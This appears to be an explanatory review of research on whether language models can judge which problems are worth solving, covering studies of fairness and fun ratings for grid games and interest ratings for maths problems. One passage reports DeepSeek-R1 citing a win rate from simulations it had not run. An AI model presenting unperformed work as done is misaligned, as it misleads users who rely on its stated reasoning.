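# Can language models judge which problems are worth solving? Tests of social and evaluative reasoning in AI

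## Solving a problem and judging whether it is worth solving

Problem evaluation means judging whether a problem, game, question or experiment is worth engaging with before anyone has solved it or seen its result. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, which appeared at the large machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, argue that this judgement is as much a part of reasoning as problem-solving, but that AI researchers have mainly tested problem-solving. For decades researchers measured AI by how well it played chess, and later Go and poker. They now also test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on mathematics, code and Pokémon. In all of these tests, a person had already decided that the task was worth doing.

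Being able to solve a problem doesn't make it worth solving. Someone with the right tools and a free Saturday may be able to repair a washing machine that no longer drains, but may still be wrong to try if the machine is fifteen years old and its bearings are about to fail. Similarly, a chemist may know how to measure a boiling point to one more decimal place and be almost certain to succeed, but the measurement may not be worth a month of work if nobody needs the extra digit.

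Collins and colleagues define the distinction precisely for games. A game has positions (states), moves (actions), rules that fix which moves are legal and where they lead, and rewards for reaching certain positions. Solving it means finding a good policy, written π(*a* | *s*), which gives the probability of choosing action *a* in state *s*. Evaluating it means estimating some property of the whole game *G*, written ψ(*G*), such as how fair it is or how much fun it would be. An evaluator may need a rough policy to do this, since it is hard to tell whether a game favours the first player without imagining a few moves, but the result is a judgment about the game as a whole. If the property depends on several smaller ones, such as whether the game is fair, whether it takes thought and how long it lasts, the evaluator also has to decide how to combine them.

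### Problem finding and metareasoning

Psychologists studied this skill in people before anyone could test it in machines. Jacob Getzels, at the University of Chicago, distinguished presented problems, which someone else has already formulated, from discovered problems, which a person has to notice and formulate themselves. As an example of a presented problem, the education site edCircuit describes a teacher who gives the prices of an apple and an orange and asks what three apples and two oranges cost. Nearly every AI benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) consists of presented problems.

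In the 1960s Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied art students who had to choose, arrange and draw some objects, so each student decided what the drawing would be about. Five professors rated the sketches without knowing who had made them. According to *Problem finding in art*, the professors found the drawings far more creative when students had spent their time working out what to draw. Five years after graduation, about half of the 31 students had given up art, and those who had succeeded were the ones who had taken this problem-finding approach. The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* traces the idea of problem-finding creativity to *The Creative Vision* (1976), the book that came out of this work.

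The study included only 31 students, and those who spent longer on their objects may have cared more about art, so the link between problem finding and success does not show that one caused the other. The study also measured success by the opinions of professors and critics, much as tests of AI models today often rely on the opinions of human raters.

Later writers narrowed the idea. The essay *Problem Finding and Problem Invention* defines problem finding as picking out the most important and tractable problems among many. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent most of his career at Bell Labs, also stressed tractability in a 1986 talk to scientists. He said that time travel and antigravity were not important problems, despite their enormous potential consequences, because nobody had a way to attack them. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of AI research agents, cites Hamming for the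 idea of research taste, which means judging, before the results are known, which research questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

People have limited time and energy, so they have to reason about how to use their own thinking, including which problem to take up, how long to stay with it and when to quit. Cognitive scientists call this metareasoning. In *Meta-reasoning*, the outline of a 2025 workshop, Wong, Mills and colleagues describe a body of work that treats people as maximising expected reward minus cost, including the effort of thinking. That approach has done well at explaining how people frame problems, choose strategies and split large goals into smaller ones.

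A theory that counts only external rewards does less well outside the laboratory. Wong and colleagues point out that the rewards of ordinary life are hard to see. Many of the problems that people adopt also look impractical. Children, for example, decide that the floor is lava and go to great trouble to stay off it. Under such a theory this would count as a mistake, but some psychologists think that such play helps to generate new ideas. Other researchers have therefore tried to describe what makes a problem worthwhile for its own sake, in terms such as novelty, interest and fun.

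### What goes into a problem's worth

The simplest version of the reward-minus-cost idea fits on one line:

expected worth = chance of success × value if solved − cost

Suppose a research group can choose between two problems. The ambitious one would be worth 100 units if solved, costs 5, and has a 2% chance of success, so its expected value is 2 − 5 = −3. The modest one would be worth 10, costs 2, and has an 80% chance, so its expected value is 8 − 2 = 6. The modest problem is the better choice, but if the ambitious one had a 20% chance of success, its expected value would be 15 and the group would do better to choose it. The choice can depend on an estimate that nobody can look up, and a model that is very good at carrying out either project may be poor at judging whether the chance of success is 2% or 20%.

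Collins and colleagues ask how much computation an evaluator should use to decide whether to engage with a problem, since a thorough enough evaluation may take as much computation as solving it.

The chance of solving a problem and the resources needed are mostly technical matters, but the value of solving it usually depends on other people. A game is fun for somebody, and a set of rules is fair or unfair to the people who have to live under it. The value of a research question depends partly on whether colleagues will build on the answer and whether another group is about to publish it. Estimating value therefore requires social reasoning, which is reasoning about what other people believe, want, feel and are likely to do. It also requires evaluative reasoning, which is judging whether something is, for example, fair, interesting, important or right. Wong and colleagues similarly observe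 that much human problem solving is collective, that people who work together may have competing goals, and that the chance to collaborate changes which problems are worth taking on.

Collins and colleagues give a practical reason to care whether AI systems have these abilities. Economists and computer scientists have begun to use AI to help design rules for people, such as rules for dividing resources. A system that proposes such rules should be able to tell whether the people who live under them would consider them fair.

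### Cheap answers and the choice of questions

Until recently, the shortage of answers hid the problem of choosing questions. In mathematics, that changed during 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the developers of Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof are both correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

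The proof is an extraordinary feat of problem-solving, but people chose the problem. Riemann posed the question, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put it on a list of seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize, as Pagel recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026). The work also took months of expert guidance. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October took a single prompt, according to a *Quanta Magazine* comparison cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

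Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that a model can produce a decent mathematical result in under an hour, with little or no human help. They want mathematicians to shift from competing for priority and publications to pursuing understanding, judgement and vision. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that judgement used to get so little attention because difficulty served as a rough stand-in for importance, so proving a hard theorem more or less settled whether the work mattered. Once machines can clear technical barriers on demand, difficulty no longer serves that purpose, and mathematicians have to decide openly which questions deserve discussion.

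In 2026, people apparently still chose the questions in AI research. Kanke reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks from agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own) inside four frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. By then, Kanke adds, the laboratories were reporting that agents wrote much of their code and supported a fast-growing number of experiments.

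METR's finding concerns reliance on models, not their ability. A laboratory might have humans set the agenda because its models choose problems badly, or because its managers want to stay in control regardless of what the models can do. Tests of problem evaluation could help distinguish these explanations.

The finding may also soon be out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a later, separate study of one company. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises its main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it tells us much more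 about how fast AI helps people solve problems than about whether AI can choose them. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from past data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027. The extrapolation could easily be wrong, but if it is roughly right, models will soon be making choices that few people have tested them on.

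### Is judging worth only more prediction?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that evaluating problems is a separate ability from solving them. On this view, calling a game fun means predicting what its players will report, and calling an experiment worthwhile means predicting what it will yield. Since prediction is itself a problem to solve, a model that solves problems well enough should also judge them well, and special tests of judgement would not measure anything new.

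The sceptic is right that some judgements are ordinary problem solving. Collins and colleagues sort questions about games by how hard the answer is to compute and how hard it is to define. Whether a game is cooperative or competitive is usually easy both to define and to compute. The expected result under best play can take a great deal of computing, but a small enough game has a correct number, and finding it is ordinary problem solving. Weighing human lives against irreplaceable works of art takes only a trivial sum once somebody has put a value on each, but people disagree about the values. Fun is hard both to define and to compute.

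If people cannot agree on what counts as the answer, a predictor has nothing definite to predict. Tests of judgement need a reference standard to score the model against, such as human ratings, expert preferences, citations or the results of experiments. Collins and colleagues ask whose evaluations should be the standard. If people's evaluations are used, researchers must decide which people and how much experience they should have. Scores may differ if the standard is a perfectly rational player instead. In their study, the models that came closest to optimal play matched the human ratings less closely. Choosing between these standards requires a judgement of worth that accurate forecasting does not provide.

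The sceptic is still right that a high score shows only that a model can predict the reference standard researchers have chosen. If political scientists' ratings of research proposals follow fashion, a model that matches them has learned the fashion. This is a weakness of the test, and every test of this kind has it to some degree.

Braverman takes a stronger position, arguing that a theorem's significance comes from the value people assign to it, so a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*", however capable it becomes. Braverman is happy for mathematicians to use AI to explore and evaluate questions, but holds that the authority to decide what matters stays with people. This position is compatible with testing how well a model predicts what mathematicians will value, but not with treating a good score as a reason to hand the decision over.

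Grading an answer is a third task, easily confused with judging a problem because both end in a score. A grader can compare the answer with the question. Lean's checkers did this for the Riemann hypothesis, but they would also have passed a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, because they check only whether each step follows. A mathematician deciding ten years earlier whether to work on the hypothesis had no proof to look at. In experimental fields too, opinions of a research idea can change once somebody has carried it out, as Kanke notes. A model can therefore be an excellent grader and still be little help to users deciding what to work on next.

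### How researchers score a judgement

When people and models rate the same items on a scale, researchers often compare their ratings using R², which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the share of the variation in one set of ratings that the other accounts for. It is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an R² of 0.25. R² ignores constant errors, so a model that rates every game ten points higher than people do can still reach 1, because its ratings rise and fall with theirs.

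People disagree with one another, so even a very good model will usually fall short of an R² of 1. To estimate how high a model could reasonably score, researchers split the human raters into two halves and measure how well the halves agree, which gives a figure called the noise ceiling. Collins and colleagues found a noise ceiling of 0.82 for judgements of how games would turn out, so a model with an R² of 0.41 is halfway to the ceiling. Each half contains fewer people than the full group, which makes its averages noisier, and unless researchers correct for this, a strong model can score slightly above the ceiling.

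Other tests use pairwise comparison, in which the model sees two options, such as two research proposals, and picks the better one. Guessing scores 50% on average. Whether a higher score could be luck depends on the number of pairs. With 100 pairs, guessing scores between 40% and 60% about 95 times in 100, so a score of 57% could well be luck. With 1,000 pairs, that range shrinks to roughly 47% to 53%, so 57% is very unlikely to be luck.

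A model can score well above chance without judging worth. If experts preferred the longer proposal in 60 pairs out of 100, a program that counted words and always picked the longer proposal would score 60%. Length would then be a surface cue, a feature that helps predict the reference standard but has no bearing on the worth of the thing judged.

A model can also score higher by remembering answers if its training data contain the test items or their answers, a problem called contamination. A model that remembers the answers to 30 pairs out of 100 and guesses on the other 70 should get about 30 + 35 = 65 right without judging any of them. Collins and colleagues reduced this risk by using board games, most of them previously unpublished. Contamination is much harder to avoid with famous problems, since the training data contain many statements that the Riemann hypothesis matters.

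Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many researchers instead use an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. Kanke cites work in which language models strongly tended to approve research proposals when asked whether they were sound. Suppose experts would approve 50 of 100 proposals and an AI judge approves 90, including all of the experts' 50. The judge agrees with the experts on 60 proposals but approves 40 of the 50 they would reject. Errors that models share are harder to spot. In the games study, language models without special training in reasoning gave payoff ratings that were more like one another's than like people's, even when the models came from different companies. An AI judge may therefore agree with the model under test because both are wrong in the same way.

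## Board games: judging whether a new game is fair or fun

Collins and colleagues tested language models on two-player board games in the style of tic-tac-toe, in which players take turns placing pieces on a grid and try to make a row. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had designed the games and collected the human ratings for a companion study of how people think about unfamiliar games, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*.

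The set has 121 games, including tic-tac-toe. In 41 of them, only the board and the length of the winning row vary. For example, players might need seven in a row on a 10 × 10 board or three in a row on a strip of five squares. In the other 80, a rule changes too. In some, the player who makes a row loses. In others, diagonals don't count for one or both players, or one player places two pieces on the opening turn.

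A group of 238 people, recruited online, estimated how the games would end, and a separate group of 246 rated how fun they would be. Each person saw ten games plus tic-tac-toe, which gave about 20 ratings per game. Participants judged the games without having played them. They read the rules, had to think for at least a minute, and could try out moves on an empty board.

The two questions differ in how an evaluator combines the answers to smaller questions, or subqueries, about the game. For fairness, there is a formula. Participants gave the chance of a draw and the chance that the first player wins if there is no draw, and the researchers combined the two answers into an expected payoff for the first player:

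payoff = P(no draw) × [P(first player wins | no draw) − P(second player wins | no draw)]

The payoff is the first player's chance of winning minus their chance of losing. It runs from −1, when the first player always loses, to +1, when the first player always wins, and 0 means neither side has an advantage.

Fun has no such formula. The instructions let people and models define it however they wished, so they had to choose the subqueries as well as the weights. People disagreed more about fun than about payoff, as Collins and colleagues expected for a question that is hard to quantify. The noise ceiling was 0.60 for fun and 0.82 for payoff.

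### A game with two defensible answers

In one of the 121 games, three in a row wins on a 4 × 4 board, but only the second player can win on a diagonal. On average, people put the chance of a draw at about 40% and the chance of a first-player win at about 30%, which leaves about 30% for a first-player loss. The first player's payoff is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, or −0.08 before rounding, so people thought the game was roughly fair.

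With best play the first player always wins, so the game's payoff is +1. The first player opens on one of the four central squares. The second player's reply leaves at least one of the row and column through that square free of enemy pieces. The first player puts a second piece beside the first, in the middle of that free line, leaving an empty square at each end. Filling either end makes three in a row, and the second player can block only one. The second player has just two pieces on the board by then and cannot win first.

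Collins and colleagues list GPT-5's estimates at three reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. GPT-5 was the newest model they tested. The distances below are calculated from those estimates. The last row shows a hypothetical model that calls the game perfectly fair.

| Estimate | Payoff | Distance from best play (+1) | Distance from people's mean (−0.08) |
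|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | −0.26 | 1.26 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.08 |
| Imaginary model | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

The high-effort answer is perfect by one standard but the worst of the four by the other. The human mean is uncertain because there were so few raters (95% interval −0.30 to 0.17), but +1 is far outside that range.

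Two related games help explain people's answer. On the same board, people expected a payoff of about 0.5 under ordinary rules and about 0.4 when neither player could win diagonally. The forced win never uses a diagonal, so the payoff under best play is +1 in all three games. People seem to have assumed that a handicap for the first player cancels the advantage of moving first. That is wrong for players who know the forced win, but it may be about right for two players who haven't noticed it.

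### How people might do it

How could anyone estimate a payoff without playing? In the human study, Collins and colleagues propose that people imagine a few quick matches and keep count of how they end. They built a computer model of this process, the Intuitive Gamer, which looks only one move ahead. It scores each empty square by the row that a piece there would make, the opponent's row it would block, and its closeness to the centre on a scale from 0 to 1:

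value of a move = 2^(own row) + 2^(blocked row − 0.5) + 2^(closeness to centre)

In a game of four in a row, the Intuitive Gamer model scores making a row of three as 2³ = 8, and stopping the opponent from making one as 2^2.5, or about 5.7. The exponent for blocking is lower by 0.5 to reflect an old finding that people weigh attack above defence, but this reduction doesn't apply when the block would prevent an immediate loss. The model then picks a move at random, with better moves much more likely, so the imagined matches can differ. It plays both sides to the end six times and averages the results. The researchers chose six because that number best reproduced how much people's answers varied.

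They compared the Intuitive Gamer with agents that think less or more. The Random Gamer makes any legal move. The Expert Gamer looks about five moves ahead, and Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method used by the Go program AlphaGo, explores thousands of continuations before each move. The Intuitive Gamer's payoffs matched people's with an R² of 0.81, close to the noise ceiling of 0.82. R² was 0.47 for random play, 0.65 for the Expert Gamer and 0.60 for tree search. The Intuitive Gamer also examined only about 57 positions per move, compared with about 31,000 for the Expert Gamer and 523,000 for tree search. Earlier, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, captured people's judgements with a similar model that used a small number of unfinished matches.

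A close fit does not prove that people run matches in their heads. On the trial board, participants started only 1.6 matches per game on average when judging payoffs, and some appeared to click without a plan. Still, they were using more than the basic features of the rules. A regression that used only features of the description, such as whether the board was square or diagonals counted, reached an R² of just 0.33 on games it had not been fitted to.

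People's estimates also predicted how real games turned out. When 302 other participants played 40 of the games and tic-tac-toe against one another, one match per game, the Intuitive Gamer predicted the average results with an R² of 0.72, and people's advance estimates did about as well. The results did not follow what best play would produce. The human ratings are therefore a reasonable guide to how games between beginners turn out, even where they are wrong about best play.

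### Language models on fairness

In the study of language models, Collins and colleagues gave nine models lightly edited versions of the instructions given to people, and put each question to each model 20 times to match the 20 or so people. Three were ordinary language models: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. These were tested both with only a number as the answer and with intermediate steps written out first (chain of thought). The other six were reasoning models, which are trained to write out such steps before answering. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and the other seven came out in between. By late 2026 even the newest was more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

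The researchers could compute or estimate the payoff under best play for 78 of the 121 games. They took some values from published analyses. For other games, they had tree search play itself 50 times and accepted the result if all 50 matches ended the same way. The table gives the R² between the estimates and the best-play payoffs, the share of games in which the estimate was within 0.5 of the payoff, and the average distance between the two.

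| Judge | R² with best play | Within 0.5 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.62 | 69% | 0.32 |
| Random Gamer | 0.39 | 57% | 0.43 |
| Intuitive Gamer | 0.69 | 75% | 0.25 |
| Expert Gamer | 0.87 | 92% | 0.08 |
| Tree search | 0.89 | 91% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.31 | 60% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 0.38 | 59% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.43 | 64% | 0.40 |
| o1 | 0.50 | 72% | 0.35 |
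| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 84% | 0.22 |
| o3 | 0.71 | 83% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 88% | 0.15 |

Tree search's score overstates its ability because some of the answers used for scoring came from tree search itself. The game-playing agents also received the rules as working code, while the language models had to interpret them from a sentence.

Even so, the direct answers of three older models, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 (R² of 0.19) and DeepSeek-V3 (0.35), had a lower R² than the averages of matches in which both sides moved at random. These models must have read a great deal about tic-tac-toe, Connect 4 and Gomoku (five in a row on a large board), but that reading helped them judge the balance of a new game less than a few random matches would have. Writing out some reasoning helped a little, and the better reasoning models did much better.

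### Why the fit to people got worse

Of the models tested, o3 gave payoff estimates closest to people's. From GPT-4 through o1 to o3, the estimates from OpenAI's models got closer both to people's estimates and to the payoffs under best play. GPT-5's estimates were even closer to the best-play payoffs than o3's, but further from people's estimates.

This is largely because people's estimates have an R² of only 0.62 with best play, as the table shows. A model that reproduced best play exactly on those 78 games would therefore also have an R² of 0.62 with people, well short of the noise ceiling. A weak model can improve by both standards at once, because people and best play agree on the obvious cases, such as a 5 × 5 game in which two in a row wins. Once a model is about as accurate as people, it can improve further only by correctly judging games that people get wrong, which moves its estimates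 away from theirs.

People rarely give extreme answers, but their caution can't explain the gap, because shrinking every estimate by the same proportion doesn't change R², and neither does adding a constant error. In a 3 × 3 game that takes only two in a row to win, for example, people's mean estimate of the first player's payoff was 0.78, although the first player can always win. GPT-5's fit can fall only if it places games differently from people relative to one another, as it did with the handicap games. For the 4 × 4 game above, its medium-effort estimate was 0.69 and people's was −0.08. For the same rules on a 5 × 5 board, the estimates were 0.49 and 0.00.

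The wording of the question may partly explain the mismatch with people's judgements. The instructions told people and models to assume that both players play "reasonably", and a strong player might think that any reasonable opponent would spot a forced win. When Collins and colleagues replaced "reasonably" with "optimally", every model they tried this on matched people less well. o3's estimates moved almost as close to best play as GPT-5's, while those of GPT-5 and o1 hardly moved closer. o3 seems to have been estimating the results of ordinary play and to have been able to estimate those of perfect play when asked, whereas GPT-5 seems to have been estimating something close to best play all along. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is harder to steer towards the judgements of beginners. A prompt describing two people playing for the first time would test this more directly than changing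 "reasonably" to "optimally".

More reasoning effort also brought o3 and GPT-5 closer to best play, but it barely changed their overall fit to people. The effect on single games could be large. In a 5 × 5 game of three in a row, where the first player can win only on diagonals, GPT-5's estimate went from −0.63 at low effort to −0.21 at medium and 1.00 at high. The high-effort answer is right, because the trick from the 4 × 4 game works along the two diagonals through the centre. At low effort, the model judged a certain win to be a probable loss. A user who asked whether the rules were fair would have got opposite answers depending on the effort setting.

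### What makes a game look fun

A fair game isn't necessarily fun. Collins and colleagues found that people expected nearly every match of three-in-a-row on a strip of five squares to end in a draw. The payoff was 0, which is perfectly fair, but the average fun rating was 11.8 out of 100. People found some unfair games more fun. They gave 56.2 to a 5 × 5 game in which the first player needs four in a row and the second only three, although they expected a payoff of −0.6. The highest rating, 72.4, went to a 5 × 5 game in which three in a row loses, and the lowest, 6.5, went to a 5 × 5 game that the first player wins by placing two pieces side by side.

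Three measurements from the Intuitive Gamer's imagined matches accounted for most of the variation in these ratings:

- balance, which is highest when each side wins half the matches and there are no draws;
- reward for thinking, measured by how often the Intuitive Gamer beats a player who moves at random;
- length, with a preference for games that are neither very short nor very long.

A regression on all three reached an R² of 0.57, close to the noise ceiling of 0.60. Removing balance worsened the fit most. The researchers had to estimate the weights from the ratings, but the result held when they used half the games to estimate the weights and then predicted the ratings of the other half. Adding a count of the rules that differ from tic-tac-toe barely improved the fit, so people were not simply rewarding novelty.

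Some evidence suggests that these ratings reflect what people want to do. Players in the live matches could offer a draw, and the opponent had to decide whether to stop or carry on. Players made 142 offers across 1,808 matches, and opponents rejected 59 of them. Opponents were somewhat more willing to play on in games that other people had rated as fun, even when their chances of winning a bonus were a little worse. The analysis was exploratory and the number of offers is small, but it is one of the few checks of fun ratings against how people choose to spend their time.

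Playing changed people's judgments of fun more than their judgments of fairness. After one match, their payoff estimates still closely followed those that others had made before playing. Their fun ratings followed the earlier ratings less closely, and raters also agreed with one another less. The noise ceiling for the games people played was 0.69 before play and 0.49 after. Length mattered more to fun ratings after a match, while balance and thinking mattered less. A model that matches the original ratings therefore predicts what people expect to enjoy. People have to rely on those expectations when choosing a game, but they are only a rough guide to what people will enjoy.

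The games people invent also differ from the games they say they like. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025), participants invented grid games. People tend to rate games with few draws as more fun, but the participants proposed games they expected to end in a draw fairly often. They also tended to rate their games as fair, although they were asked only for a fun game. One suggested explanation is that games with few draws are hard to design, so inventors settle for fair ones.

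### Language models on fun

When Collins and colleagues asked models to rate how fun games were without writing out any reasoning, the ratings matched people's poorly. Reasoning models generally did better, but a more advanced model was not reliably closer to people than its predecessor. More capable models' payoff estimates did come steadily closer to the payoff under best play, but there is no computed answer for fun.

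The researchers had o3 label which factors were mentioned in each passage from the models whose reasoning they could read. Nearly every passage mentioned challenge and strategic depth. Llama 3.1 mentioned balance in only 48% of its answers and GPT-4 in 56%, compared with 86% for both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Balance mattered most in the analysis of people's ratings, so a model that leaves it out half the time is probably missing something. Mentions of length ranged from 53% for Llama 3.1 to 91% for DeepSeek-R1. Novelty, which hardly helped to explain people's ratings, came up in between 48% and 74% of the passages. These counts don't show how much weight a factor carried in the final rating. The labels also come from a single pass by o3, and two of the researchers checked only a few by hand.

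The written reasoning could contain serious errors that were not apparent from the rating alone. DeepSeek-R1 was asked about a 4 × 9 game of four in a row, in which players may place a piece on any empty square. Its reasoning mistakenly applied the rules of Connect 4, treating the columns as stacks that fill up. It then cited a first-player win rate of about 75% from simulations it had not run, and rated the game 38. People rated it 52.8 and expected it to be even.

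Combining subqueries can hide a mistake. For seven in a row on a 10 × 10 board, DeepSeek-R1 put the chance of a draw at a sensible 95%, but it put the first player's chance of winning if there is no draw at only 5%, which would make moving first a severe disadvantage. The resulting payoff is 0.05 × (0.05 − 0.95) = −0.045, which is not far from people's 0.1, so the payoff alone would not reveal the mistake.

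Averages hide disagreement among people too. For at least one game, the fun ratings formed two clusters, one from people who expected to like it and one from people who did not, so few ratings were near the mean. GPT-5 was among the few models whose 20 answers also split into two groups.

### Simulation and wasted effort

Reasoning models may have done better than ordinary ones because they play out matches, as the Intuitive Gamer does. The overall pattern of answers fits this explanation, since o3's payoffs resembled the Intuitive Gamer's and GPT-5's resembled those of tree search. OpenAI does not reveal these two models' reasoning, so Collins and colleagues could look for simulated play only in the other three reasoning models.

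They found less of it than one might expect from the scores. The percentages below are the shares of passages in which o3, again the labeller, found each method. Payoff questions come first and fun questions second. A passage can contain more than one method.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing out moves | 15% / 11% | 35% / 21% | 44% / 41% |
| Comparing with other games | 77% / 99% | 77% / 94% | 83% / 98% |
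| Calculating | 45% / 15% | 38% / 12% | 47% / 26% |

The models mostly reasoned by analogy with familiar games. Of the three, Gemini 2.5 Pro played out moves most often and came closest to best play, while DeepSeek-R1 played them out least often and was furthest from it. Three models are too few to show that playing out moves caused the difference, and a model may also play out moves without writing them down.

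Collins and colleagues used the number of reasoning tokens, the small chunks of text that a model produces before its answer, as a rough measure of effort, and the amounts were hard to explain. The models did not use measurably more tokens on games that differed more from tic-tac-toe, though a good judge of problems would ideally spend more effort on hard or unfamiliar cases. Token counts were also not strongly related to how far an answer was from people's answers or from best play. The models generally used far fewer tokens on questions about fun than on questions about payoff, even though fun is vaguer and may require several estimates. For payoff questions, the models other than DeepSeek-R1 tended somewhat to use more tokens on the same games, but for fun questions there was almost no such relation.

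This is a practical weakness for a system meant to decide what deserves attention. If a model uses as much computation on an obvious draw as on a puzzle, the effort of judging many problems can outweigh the benefit of choosing well among them. The Intuitive Gamer's results show that a judgement made with little computation can be good enough, at least on these boards, where its judgements from six shallow matches were closer to best play than people's were.

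### How far the results reach

All 121 games involve placing pieces in rows on a grid, with no hidden information or luck, so they cover a narrow range even of board games. The researchers began testing others by asking six of the language models about 16 variants each of Reversi, Hex, Yavalath and a cooperative tic-tac-toe in which both players win or both lose. Reasoning and non-reasoning models disagreed most about the cooperative games. There were no human ratings for these additional games, so the results show only that the models differ, not which of them judge well.

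Asking o3 about draws before wins hardly changed its estimated payoffs, so the fairness results are fairly robust to this small change of prompt. But the researchers tried this with only one model, and changing a single word, from "reasonably" to "optimally", had already made a considerable difference.

Contamination is a bigger worry for future tests than it was in 2025, when most of the games were new. The human study lists every game with its average ratings, and the researchers have put the individual answers online. Newer models may have been trained on this data, so a high score on the same 121 games would be hard to interpret. New variants are easy to invent, but about 20 more people would have to rate each one.

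The raters were beginners at these games. Most knew tic-tac-toe, experience with Connect 4 varied, and few had played Gomoku. Experienced players might find the forced win in the 4 × 4 game at once and rate it both unfair and dull. The right standard seems to depend on the purpose of the judgement. The beginners' estimates did well at predicting how a game will go between people who have never seen it, which is what someone choosing a game for a family evening wants to know. But someone writing rules for a tournament, or for dividing money, has to expect players to keep looking for an advantage until they find one. For that purpose, the human average of −0.08 would be dangerously misleading, and GPT-5's answer of +1 is more useful.

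## Mathematics problems: judging what is interesting

Long before language models, a few programs explored mathematics on their own, using rules their programmers had written by hand to choose which ideas to pursue, as Gangloff (2026) recounts in *What makes a theorem interesting?* Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) worked on elementary set theory and number theory. It rated each concept by features such as the number of its examples and its links to other highly rated concepts, then used the ratings to choose what to explore next. It rediscovered the prime numbers by doing so. Fajtlowicz's Graffiti (1988) kept a conjecture only if earlier ones did not already imply it. HR (2000), by Simon Colton and colleagues, scored ideas for novelty, surprisingness, applicability and comprehensibility.

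Even with these rules, people had to do a lot of the sorting. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024) reports that early versions of Graffiti produced an overwhelming number of conjectures, a difficulty known as the "Sorcerer's Apprentice Problem". Programs of this kind often needed hundreds of rules, which were hard to carry over to another field. A language model needs no such rules, because it can rate any problem stated in words. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested how closely such ratings match people's.

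### Rating competition problems

Mishra and colleagues recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The researchers took eight problems from the AMC 8 and AMC 12, two American school competitions, and wrote a variant of each by hand, usually by changing the numbers or by adding or removing a step. In one original, Lucius counts backward from 100 by sevens and the solver must find his tenth number, while the variant asks for his fifth. They added two controls, a demanding system of equations and "What is 28 + 13?", for a total of 18 problems.

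Each participant rated ten problems. Two were controls that everyone saw, and each of the other eight appeared as either the original or its variant. Each version received about 30 ratings, and each control about twice as many. Participants had to think about each problem for at least a minute before rating how interesting and how difficult it was from 0 to 100. They could interpret "interesting" as they wished. The researchers gave 12 language models nearly the same instructions and collected 20 answers per problem from each. The models included o3, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, as well as small open models such as Mistral 7B. None of the 12 is current at the end of 2026.

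The models' R² with people on average interest ratings ranged from 0.48 to 0.78, against a noise ceiling of 0.72. The three Mistral models matched people's interest ratings most closely, but most of them matched difficulty ratings poorly, and the other model families tended to do better there.

With so few problems, these figures are rough. The 95% interval for the noise ceiling runs from 0.53 to 0.87, which covers nearly the whole range of the models' scores. The 16 competition problems are also eight pairs of very similar problems, so they provide less evidence than 16 unrelated problems would. The study supports the claim that models broadly agree with people about these problems, but it can't rank the models reliably.

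### Matching the spread of opinion

A model can match people's average rating of a problem without reflecting their disagreement. Suppose four people rate a problem 20, 40, 60 and 80, and a model answers 50 four times. Both averages are 50, but the model's answers don't show that some people like the problem and others don't. Mishra and colleagues measured the difference between the two sets of ratings with the Wasserstein distance. For lists of equal length, this is the average gap between ratings after sorting both lists and pairing them in order. Here the gaps are 30, 10, 10 and 30, so the distance is 20. If the model had answered 25, 45, 55 and 75, the distance would have been 5.

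The table gives the distance from people's interest ratings, averaged over the problems. Lower is better.

| Judge | Distance |
|---|---|
| One half of the people, compared with the other half | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 |
| o3 | 21.9 |
| Best pool: three Mistral models and o3 | 9.1 |
| Worst pool: GPT-5 and o3 | 20.6 |

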